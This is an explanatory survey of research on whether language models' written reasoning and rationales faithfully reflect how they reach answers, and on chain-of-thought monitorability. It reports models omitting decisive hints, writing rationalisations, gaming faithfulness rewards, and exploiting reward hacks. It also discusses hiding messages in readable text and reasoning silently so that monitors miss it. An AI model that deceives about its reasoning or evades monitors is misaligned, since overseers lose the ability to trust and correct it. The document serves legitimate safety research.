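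Quiet-STaR provides some support for this. Zelikman and colleagues did not reward the thoughts for being readable, but expected them to be at least partly understandable because a model trained on human language wrote them. In one helpful thought, the model recalled that magnesium nitride forms from magnesium and nitrogen, which helped it predict that the procedure begins with heating the magnesium. Another was the fragment "in some sense - to be the more", which is English but explains very little. The researchers selected these examples, which therefore do not show how common readable thoughts are.

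The researchers also observed that it is hard for a model to learn to write thoughts and interpret them at the same time. A thought is useful only if the model knows how to use it, and the model learns that from the thoughts it has already written. This made training unstable, and without the mixing head the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts. The results of Viteri and colleagues also fit the reply, since reasoning that became more useful to one model became more useful to others.

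Pretraining does not guarantee that the text stays meaningful. *Explanation Bottleneck Models* also started from a network that could write English, but its text became gibberish without a penalty. STaR's step-by-step working for addition also became gibberish when sampling was more random. Neither case shows that the gibberish was a useful code, since the first system still had access to the image and the second stopped improving. STaR's rationales also drifted from the style of the original examples once the prompt no longer included them.

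The reply therefore explains well why a model's reasoning starts as readable English, but gives a weaker reason to expect it to stay that way. Changing the code is a one-time difficulty, while a shorter or more informative code could increase reward for the rest of training. A limit on length would increase that advantage, because ordinary prose uses many words that the model may not need. A model can also easily make small changes from the start, such as dropping a connecting word or using a hesitant phrase to mark a likely wrong answer, while still writing in English. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models go further and hide messages in readable text.

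Even if every word kept its ordinary meaning, the rationale could give a false account of the decision. Pretraining text includes many justifications that people wrote after making up their minds, and a model can learn to write those too. It might choose the screwdriver because "screw" and "screwdriver" often occur together, but write that a screwdriver fits the slot.

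## Do models trained to give reasons use those reasons?

Rewarding a model for correct answers does not stop it from writing false reasons for them. Researchers have tried to fix this by training the model to imitate reasons that people wrote, and by checking the model's own reasons and rewarding the ones that pass. Imitation tends to make the text plausible without making it faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned, because the people who wrote the examples did not know how a model would reach the answer.

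### Three orders

Whether a reason can affect the answer depends on when the model writes it.

- reason first: the reason is part of the input to the answer and can change it, though a model that still sees the question may ignore the reason
- answer first: the reason comes too late to change the answer, but it may still describe correctly how the model reached it
- joint: one network learns to produce both, so training on reasons can change its answers even if no reason is ever an input to an answer

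Many joint models also write the answer before the reason.

### Imitating human reasons

*e-SNLI* (Camburu et al., 2018) collected human explanations for about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" implies that a man is touching a truck, because leaning over it involves touching it. The researchers trained one model to choose the label first and another to write the explanation first, then graded the models' explanations for 100 test pairs by hand.

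| | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label first | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explanation first | 81.7% | 64.3% |

The order accounts for only part of the difference in explanations. The explanation-first model also had an attention mechanism, and it scored 49.8% without it. The researchers also chose the label-first model for its label accuracy.

In the explanation-first system, a separate network chose the label from the explanation alone. The researchers concluded that the system's correct labels were more likely to rest on the right reasons. But a network given only a human explanation could predict the label 96.8% of the time, and the phrasing often reveals the label. People tended to write "X implies Y" for one label and "just because X doesn't mean Y" for another. The labelling network could therefore rely on the form of the explanation rather than its content, much as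 the comma-counting classifier did.

Correct explanations are harder to produce by a shortcut than correct labels. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations. A correct explanation is therefore some evidence that the model used both sentences, but it isn't evidence that the label depended on the explanation.

*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes a system called CAGE. A language model trained on human explanations writes a reason, and a second model is given both the question and the reason and chooses among the possible answers. On questions with three options, the reasons raised accuracy from 63.8% to 72.6%. On a harder version with five options, accuracy was 55.7% with the reasons and 56.7% without them.

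In some failures on the harder version, the second model ignored a good reason. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, the generated reason was that a dresser drawer was the only place for linens, but the second model chose a different option. This kind of system can also follow a bad reason. When the researchers wrote misleading explanations for 50 questions, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, well below the 50% that the model reached without explanations.

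### Reasons that contradict each other

The reasons a model relies on may still be unreliable. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for contradictions in the explanation-first model from *e-SNLI*. They took an explanation the model had written, such as "Snowboarding is done outside", and reversed it by removing a "not" or changing the template. They then used another network to generate a new second sentence that might lead the model to write the reversed explanation, and ran the model on it to check.

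Given a description of a man snowboarding in midair, the model labeled "A guy is outside in the snow" as following from it, and gave the explanation that snowboarding is done outside. It labeled "The guy is outside" as contradicting the description, and gave the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside". An automated search starting from 9,824 test pairs found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations like these. The researchers estimated that about 443 of them involved realistic sentences. They found none when they looked through examples by hand.

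A contradiction does not prove that either explanation is unfaithful. The researchers point out that a model might detect a dog in a picture when asked about animals but miss it when asked about huskies. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" would then both accurately describe what the model had detected. In the snowboarding case, the model based its labels on the explanations alone, so each contradictory explanation did produce its label. Even so, reading the explanations gives little idea of what the model will do next.

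### How closely do answers and reasons go together?

Hase and colleagues compared four ways of producing reasons, using their leakage-adjusted score, shown here in percentage points.

| Source of the reason | Commonsense questions | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 14.7 | 4.3 |
| Separate model, from the question alone | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Separate model, one reason for each possible answer | 10.3 | 6.7 |
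| Joint model, from the question alone | −7.1 | −15.8 |
| Joint model, for the answer it chose | −1.3 | 4.3 |

Reasons written for a particular answer did better than reasons written from the question alone, which can defend the wrong answer. The joint model's reasons misled the observer in this way. In the best method, one model writes a case for every possible answer and another picks the answer whose case it rates strongest, so the reasons can affect the choice. But each case argues for a conclusion fixed in advance, and a user who sees only the winning case does not learn what was wrong with the others.

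People's ratings did not track this score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether an observer could guess the answer from the explanation alone. Developers who train on human ratings may therefore get explanations that restate the answer.

The researchers also tried training the joint models directly on the observer's success, with a penalty for giving the answer away. With their more stable training method, only one of four changes in the score was statistically significant.

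Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, questioned whether a reason should have to make sense without the question. For a question about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, the human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". This explanation makes sense beside the question, but people rarely write reasons that stand alone. On the five-option commonsense questions, a model choosing the answer from human reasons was right 68.6% of the time without the question and 80.8% with it. On the sentence pairs, where annotators had been told to write self-contained explanations, the figures were 97.7% and 98.7%. Requiring a model to answer from the reason alone thus pushes people and models towards a less natural kind of reason.

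They therefore turned to joint models and tested whether the answer and the reason depend on the same things. In one test, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the model's representation of the input. Answers and reasons both withstood moderate noise and failed at about the same noise level. At that level, the explanation for the hamburger question became "a hamburger is a hamburger". In the other test, they hid the input words that most affected the answer and retrained the model. This harmed the reasons more than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that mattered for the reasons also harmed the answers.

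Wiegreffe and her co-authors describe both results as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Noise in the input would damage both the answer and the explanation even if the network computed them separately, and the important words in a question matter both for answering it and for writing a plausible justification.

### Tying the reason to a program

A program can check some claims automatically, such as whether a proof is valid or how a program's running time grows with the size of its input. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, used such checks to train rationales. Their model receives an input, writes a rationale and then states a claim. A small classifier takes the average of the model's activations over the rationale and tries to predict the checking program's verdict. Training minimises

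next-word error + λ₁ · claim error + λ₂ · classifier error

The idea is that a rationale should contain the information that decides the claim. Coupling is the classifier's accuracy, and swap influence measures how much its predictions follow a rationale swapped in from another example.

In the main experiment, the model explained short computer programs and made 12 claims about each, including its running time and the type of algorithm. Training with the classifier term worked almost perfectly by two measures, with coupling at 0.986 and swap influence at 0.978. Without the term, they were 0.286 and −0.033.

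The explanations were fluent but described the wrong programs. Given selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item in a list, the model correctly claimed that the running time grows with the square of the list's length. But its explanation began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave a running time proportional to the length. Explanations stated the right running time in only about 18% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing among three classes. Their word overlap with the reference explanations was 0.29 with the classifier term and 0.30 without it. (An earlier run had produced garbled text, which the researchers traced to a fault in how they converted tokens to words.)

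These results can coexist because the classifier uses activations, and neither score compares the words with the program. As in *CASE*, the activations can hold information about the input that the words do not, so the activation at "sum" can hold the fact that the program is a slow sorting routine. Two variations support this account:

- When the classifier received the model's word probabilities instead of its activations, coupling fell to 0.70 and swap influence to −0.15.
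- When the claims could draw only on the explanation's positions and not on the program, 80% of them were still correct, yet none of 20 explanations described its program's behaviour correctly.

The information reached the claims through the model's activations at the explanation's tokens, even though the explanation's text didn't contain it. Activations over a rationale can even cause a claim. In a simpler synthetic task, the researchers transplanted these activations from one example to another after the first layer. The claim matched the transplanted activations in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model trained without the classifier term.

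Raising the classifier term's weight, λ₂, from 1 to 10,000 did not improve the text. The classifier's error was close to zero within one pass through the data, so a larger weight had almost nothing to magnify. Starting from a model that could already write English did not help either.

The researchers had deliberately trained the model's text on explanations that did not match the programs, so the mismatched explanations it wrote were expected. The experiment shows that a near-perfect coupling score cannot distinguish accurate explanations from mismatched ones, but it does not show that training on accurate explanations would also produce mismatches. In a similar test on formal proofs, when the researchers paired a valid proof with a rationale that described it as failing, a classifier trained on the rationale's activations predicted failure. The classifier had learned what the rationale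 implied, regardless of whether the proof was valid. Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that a reward has to apply to the words the model produces.

### Rewarding a model for admitting an influence

Such a reward needs a way to tell which reasons are true. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used the model's own behaviour to do this. They hid each word of a text in turn, found the one whose absence most reduced the probability of the model's answer, and trained the model to name it. An explanation passed their test if hiding the named word changed the answer. For a 13-billion-parameter model classifying the sentiment of short texts, the share of explanations that passed rose from 14% to 26%. Training on correct sentiment labels instead made no difference.

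The skill partly carried over. Models trained to name one word also did better when allowed to name several, and models trained on one style of explanation improved on others, such as rewriting the sentence so that the answer would change. But a pass rate of 26% is hard to interpret, because often no single word decides the answer, and then an explanation that correctly names the most important word will still fail.

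Cheah and colleagues used a reward that also covers cases where a factor had no effect. They insert a word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into a question and record whether the model's answer changes. They then give the model the altered question with its own answer and have it write an explanation. The reward is

r = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and the answer changed, or if neither happened; otherwise r = 0

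The insertion changed the answer in half of the training examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would get an average reward of 0.5. The paper's metric is the correlation between whether an insertion changes the answer and whether the model mentions it. If 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the model mentions 40 of those and 10 of the other 50, its average reward is 0.8 and the correlation is 0.6.

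Two 8-billion-parameter models were trained on sentence pairs and questions about social situations, then tested on similar questions and on two new tasks involving common sense and general knowledge.

| Model and insertion | Similar questions, before | Similar questions, after | New tasks, before | New tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
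| Qwen, random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Qwen, opinion | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The gains on similar questions were large. On new tasks, only Qwen with inserted opinions kept its full gain, and the correlations for random words stayed close to zero. Training on one type of insertion barely helped with the other. The best such result was 0.178, for Llama, but the paper's text and table differ on which type the model was trained on.

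The researchers also trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this on familiar questions, with correlations above 0.5, but still did not mention the influence in their explanations. An explanation may omit a cause that the same model could identify if asked directly.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning written before the answer. The method adds a cue, such as a professor's opinion, to a question and shows the model's reasoning to a second model, the simulator. The reasoning passes if the simulator can use it to predict what the first model answers without the cue. If the reasoning fails, the first model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, and training favours the rewrite over the original. Training with these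 rewrites was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone.

The researchers scored how well the simulator detected cue influence, using the geometric mean of how often it caught a real influence and how often it correctly reported none. For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the score rose by about 35 points, a larger gain than they got by describing the test in the model's prompt. On general variations of a question, such as replacing "most" with "least", the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points.

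*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses the same kind of check to train explanations of a different model. It adds or removes the stated feature and tests whether that model's score changes as claimed.

### Learning the test instead of the property

A model can earn these rewards without giving a good account of its reasons. Cheah and colleagues detect mentions by looking for forms of the inserted word. In one of their examples, inserting "smilingly" changed Qwen's answer about a photo shoot from "yes" to "maybe". Before training, Qwen correctly identified the cause, writing that the sentence "introduces the idea of smiling", but the detector did not count this as a mention. After training on opinions, Qwen gave much the same explanation but used the word "smilingly", and it received the reward.

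In the other example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions. Inserting the word "tutorially" into one answer option led a model to choose a different one, which was that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. After training, the model explained that Remy would not worry about whether the directions were accurate or organised in a "tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward because it contained the word, even though it contradicts the model's answer and gives no indication that the word affected the choice.

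The gains do not seem to come from copying more of the question to include the inserted word, as Cheah and colleagues found no sign that the trained models did this. The explanations did become shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence. This makes an unwanted mention less likely but also gives the reader less information.

More generally, the reward covers only the influences that researchers know how to vary. A model could learn the narrow rule "mention other people's opinions when they change the answer" without disclosing any more of its other reasons. The weak transfer between random words and opinions suggests that much of the learning is this narrow. Hase and Potts also report that training with cues that favour an answer did not improve the reasoning when a cue counted against one. This points the same way, because a model that had learned to report whatever influenced it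 should have handled both kinds of cue.

A model could report accurately on its reasons without using any access to its own processing. Opinions probably sway a model more on hard questions, and a model could learn that pattern like any other fact about the world. Researchers could test for this by training a second model on the same examples to predict when the first changes its answer. If the second model did equally well on new tasks, the first model's reports would show no special knowledge of itself. Cheah and colleagues did not make this comparison, and Qwen's success with opinions on new tasks could come from either access to its own processing or a learned pattern.

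A model can also earn the rewards by changing its behaviour instead of its report. Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the model's answers before training and did not update those records. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the records. Hase and Potts reduced a similar risk by training the model on many of its original answers to the questions without cues, to keep those answers stable.

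None of these rewards requires the model to use its stated reasons. In the experiments of Cheah and colleagues, the answer is fixed before the explanation begins. Hase and Potts place the reasoning before the answer, but they reward it for being informative and are deliberately neutral about what the model relies on. A model that defers to a professor can get the maximum reward by admitting this and continuing to defer. This still helps someone monitoring the model, because they can correct for an influence the model admits.

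## Do a reasoning model's written steps produce its answer?

Hase and Potts rewarded models when their text mentioned what influenced them, but developers usually reward reasoning models only for correct answers. Researchers have therefore had to test whether the written steps lead to the answer and whether the text mentions the other influences on it.

The first results came from ordinary language models prompted to reason step by step. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 biased prompts on 13 reasoning tasks. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 points. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported biased answers, only one mentioned the bias. For example, when asked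 whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence, the model recognised "the eighteen" as a soccer term for the penalty area, but when the prompt was biased towards "implausible", it wrote that the phrase was not common in soccer.

In the same year, Lanham and colleagues found that cutting short or corrupting a model's reasoning rarely changed its answers to school science questions but often changed its answers to algebra problems. On most tasks, among models above about 13 billion parameters, larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without reasoning. The written steps are therefore less likely to produce the answer in a more capable model.

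### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Reinforcement learning could have made a reasoning model's written steps more faithful, because it strengthens reasoning that helps the model reach the right answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

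Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it omitted the hint (about 2,060 tokens) than when it mentioned it (about 1,440), so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. This weakens Zaman and Srivastava's argument that such texts are merely incomplete, at least if incomplete means too short to list every influence. Both models also acknowledged hints less often on graduate-level science questions than on easier general-knowledge ones. With a hint, a model can copy the suggested letter without solving the problem, so even a hard question doesn't force it to reason in writing.

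Reasoning models still did better than earlier models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Their figure for R1 is higher than Anthropic's partly because it comes from a single cue, a professor's opinion, while Anthropic averaged over six. They also found signs that training with reward models, which score how good a response looks, makes responses less faithful. That could explain some of the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models, because developers of reasoning models often leave the chain of thought out of this scoring.

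More training of the same kind did not close the gap. When Chen and colleagues continued reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks, the models acknowledged a larger share of hints at first, but this levelled off at 28% on general knowledge and 20% on graduate-level science. Chen and colleagues also built six training environments in which a hint pointed to a wrong answer and choosing that answer earned the reward. The models learned to choose it more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six environments they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. Some wrote long arguments for the wrong answer instead.

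### The same answer to opposite questions

Prompts rarely contain planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in plain questions. They asked models yes-or-no questions comparing two things, such as whether one river is longer than another, and then asked again with the two swapped. Only one river can be longer, so one answer should be yes and the other no.

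Some models repeatedly answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. Sometimes the two arguments relied on different facts about the same thing, and sometimes on different standards. The table shows how often the researchers found this pattern.

| Model | Share of question pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
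| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.04% |

A model may recall a river's length differently on two occasions, so a contradiction alone does not prove that either text is unfaithful. Random errors of recall would favour yes and no equally often, so the researchers counted only pairs in which the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. Such a lean influences the answer, but the model does not mention it in its arguments about rivers.

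The low rates for reasoning models are good news, but they cover only one kind of influence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never contradicted itself on these pairs, yet it failed to mention three out of four hints in Anthropic's experiment.

### Rationalisation and working memory

In most of these experiments, the model could have reached its answer without writing anything. Suppose a chemistry question comes with a note giving the answer as C. A model can copy the letter in one step and then write a page of chemistry that ends in C. The page is a rationalisation, even though it comes before the final answer, because the model had effectively selected C before writing it.

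Now suppose the note gives the answer's place in the list as one more than the remainder of 37 × 43 + 58 after division by 4. A model that cannot calculate this silently has to write down 1,591, then 1,649, then a remainder of 1, which gives the second option, B. The model uses the text as working memory by reading back its intermediate results, and a person who reads the same text can see that the model used the note.

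Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) compared simple and complex hints in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Models often used simple hints without saying so, as in the earlier studies. When using a hint required a calculation, they nearly always did it in their written reasoning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got a similar result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), using clues of varying difficulty.

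The architecture of transformers, the networks behind nearly all leading models, gives one reason to expect the written steps to help produce the answer. At each token, information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it at the next step. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. They add that people can by default understand this text, because models learn from human writing to use words much as people do. This claim about readability depends on how current models use language, since the architecture guarantees only that the model uses some information in the text.

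Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to write out its reasoning from its tendency to do so. A model may describe a plan it could have carried out silently. Reading that description is still useful, but a change in training could remove the habit. Even when a task requires writing, the text may show only part of the reasoning. They give the example of a hard task in which the model writes out only the harmless steps, and the incriminating ones stay in its activations.

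Whether text serves as working memory depends on the model as well as the task. Many models from 2025 would have needed written steps to do the sum in the example, but GPT-6 Astra may not.

### How much can a model do without writing?

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines models before their release. One test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve with no written working, using the estimated time a strong competition student would need. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 minutes, and no model tested earlier had got past about six. The model itself answers almost at once.

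*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks. The researchers told GPT-6 Astra to give its final answer as the first token, and confirmed that it produced no hidden reasoning tokens. The table compares its accuracy with that of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Task, with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
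| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Abstract grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

The chained lookups are the most relevant to the argument about layers. Each lookup needs the result of the one before, so the model has to carry out the steps in order. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error. But it still failed most of the time on Sudoku and KenKen, which also need many dependent steps.

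The researchers summarise such results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model gets right half the time. They estimate that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5.5. A few months earlier, their median forecast was that models would pass seven minutes by 2028.

Astra's figure is uncertain because the tests were too easy. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, and a curve fitted to the short-answer sets gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets that showed no variation gave nine minutes. One reader objected that the estimate depends heavily on the assumption of total failure, and the researchers agreed that this is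 a big limitation. Their estimate is for a 50% success rate. For an 80% success rate, with the imaginary sets included, the horizon was about a minute and a half.

The large gains in raw accuracy do not depend on these assumptions. With these gains, current models can answer many questions without the written working that a 2025 model needed. Anyone who relies on the working-memory argument has to check it again for each new model.

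The same researchers also tested filler by adding a row of counting numbers to each question. Lanham and colleagues had found that rows of dots did not help the model they tested. Counting to 500 raised Astra's accuracy by 12 points on competition mathematics and by about four points on graduate-level science. Counting to ten lowered accuracy on one set of strategy questions by 14 points.

Written reasoning may therefore help such a model partly through the extra computation rather than the words. A chain of thought could improve the answer even if its sentences contribute little, and a test that deletes the whole chain would not reveal this.

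### What makes the written steps less necessary?

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studies how well a model reasons without a chain of thought. It also studies controllability, which is how well the model can follow instructions about the content of its chain of thought, such as an instruction to solve a genetics problem without writing the word "chromosome".

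Models reason better without written steps when their base model, the model before any reasoning training, has lower perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. This makes sense because people often write down a result without the working, so a model has to compute the result internally to predict it well. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that the relationship is consistent and asks developers to publish it for their own models. Lower perplexity is the main goal of pretraining, so a developer cannot easily avoid this effect without giving up general ability.

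OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps. Forkast reported that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, running information through some of its layers repeatedly before writing a token. This allows more dependent steps per token and weakens the argument that long reasoning must pass through the text. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper and later worked at OpenAI, attributed Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence, not architecture. The OpenAI study, which he co-authored, supports his emphasis on general ability but leaves a role for architecture.

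In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, and that more reinforcement learning made them worse at it. By November, it had found that reinforcement learning can also make them better, as can training on text generated by other models. On OpenAI's test of this control, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to Forkast. If a model solves a problem without writing down a certain idea, it did not need to write it down, although it may have expressed the same idea in other words.

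These scores show what a model can do when instructed, which may differ from what it does unprompted. OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can reason silently may still write out all its steps. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which suggests that the tendency to write reasoning down is weakening along with the need to do so. Taylor and colleagues likewise found that some properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than they had expected.

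### Is the text worth reading?

Korbak and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is valuable even though it is incomplete. Reasoning models have written phrases like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and a monitor can flag those words without a full account of the computation behind them. Although a stated plan to cheat is strong evidence of a problem, harmless-looking text is weak evidence of safety if the model could have done the harmful reasoning without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues also warn of this, and say it is an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

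METR argues that a text can be informative without being faithful. In its experiments, a detector could often identify from the reasoning that a model had used a clue, even when the reasoning did not state this. For example, a rationalisation may contain unusually little chemistry, or reach the right option without support. Such signs can help someone looking for misbehaviour, but not a patient who wants to know why a system recommended a drug, because they show that the stated reason is false without revealing the real one.

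In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought presented it as a way to interpret models. They object that a transformer computes many things in parallel across all its layers, while the text gives a single sequence of steps. For example, a model may add two numbers partly by recalling the sum and partly by calculating it, but write out only the textbook method. They recommend that researchers use interventions like those described earlier to confirm that the written steps helped produce the answer before presenting them as an explanation.

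This does not contradict the case for monitoring, which can detect a problem without explaining its cause. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is an author of both papers. The hint experiments support Barez and colleagues on the question of explanation, because an account that omits the decisive influence three times in four is a poor guide to why a model answered as it did. Their objection about parallel computation is weaker, since no short explanation of a large network could list everything it computes. A summary can still be a good explanation if it includes what made the difference to the answer and describes it correctly.

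Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that calling a model's intermediate text "thinking" gives users unwarranted confidence in its answers, and that the text may help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Their group tested the second claim in *Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) by training small models to find paths through mazes. The training examples included the steps of a standard search algorithm, which a program can check one by one. Models trained on correct steps often found a valid path after writing invalid steps. When the researchers paired each maze with the steps for a different maze, the resulting models did about as well, and did better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze.

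The meaning of the steps clearly mattered little for these models. But they were trained from scratch on maze notation, so they had never learned to use words in their normal sense. In language models trained on human text, the content of the steps often does matter, as Lanham and colleagues found by corrupting the reasoning and Paul and colleagues found by swapping it. The maze results are better evidence for the narrower claim that a correct answer does not guarantee that the steps before it are correct. The counting experiment with GPT-6 Astra is some evidence for that claim in a current language model.

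Developers may be able to strengthen the link between the text and the answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for having high mutual information with the model's output. The reward needs no human labels, and because it uses no monitor, it avoids teaching the model to write whatever a monitor approves. The stage improved monitoring in all three models tested whose earlier training had made their reasoning harder to monitor, for example by compressing the text or training the model against a monitor. In models without such damage, the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, and monitors got better at predicting unsafe responses.

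As with simulatability scores, a text can do well here just by stating the answer. A model that copied a hinted letter and wrote "the answer is C" could earn the reward without mentioning the hint.

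## Can a model's activations be translated into sentences and back?

When a model solves a problem without writing out its steps, its activations still hold information about what it was doing. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is meant to make that information readable by translating an activation into text and back.

### Asking questions about activations

Earlier systems learned to describe activations from examples with known answers. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to answer questions about a chatbot's activations. They knew the right answers because they had written the chatbot's instructions. For example, if they had told the chatbot to talk like a pirate, they knew how the model should answer a question about the chatbot's tone.

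In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) added two training tasks, answering yes-or-no questions about a text and predicting the words just before or after it. They tested the resulting model, called an activation oracle, on 20 copies of a small Google model that others had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations.

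A correct answer about an activation may reveal little about the model that produced the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, point out that the answering model could work out the input text, then answer from its own knowledge. They tested Pan and colleagues' method on six sets of factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% both with this method and when given the input text instead of the activations. The secret-word test is harder to pass this way because the word does not appear in the input.

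Supervised systems like these have two other weaknesses because, unlike an NLA, they rely on questions. Researchers must already know the answers to the training questions, and a question may prompt the system to guess.

### From activation to text to activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues choose one layer of a target model, often about two-thirds of the way through. For an activation h from that layer, the NLA works in four steps:

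1. The software rescales h and inserts it into the verbalizer's prompt, in place of the vector that would normally represent a word.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, writes a description z of under 500 tokens. It never sees the text that produced h.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the chosen layer, processes z inside a fixed prompt.
4. An affine map, which multiplies by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector, converts the reconstructor's last activation into ĥ, an estimate of h.

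The last step is necessary because, as Šekrst and Geld note, the reconstructor's activation is its response to a prompt containing a description, while h is the target model's response to the original text.

Training minimises the average squared error between the two vectors:

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression to predict the true activations from the descriptions. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because the reconstruction error does not change smoothly with its choice of words. In the versions for open models, it trains with GRPO and gets a higher reward for a smaller error. The two halves train at the same time, but each update to one treats the other as fixed.

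The researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

### Why the descriptions are in English

A fresh copy of the target model cannot act as a verbalizer because it has never received a later layer's activation in place of a word, and it responds with nonsense. The researchers therefore used a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the summary.

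The warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, joint training took a day and a half on 16 specialised chips and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

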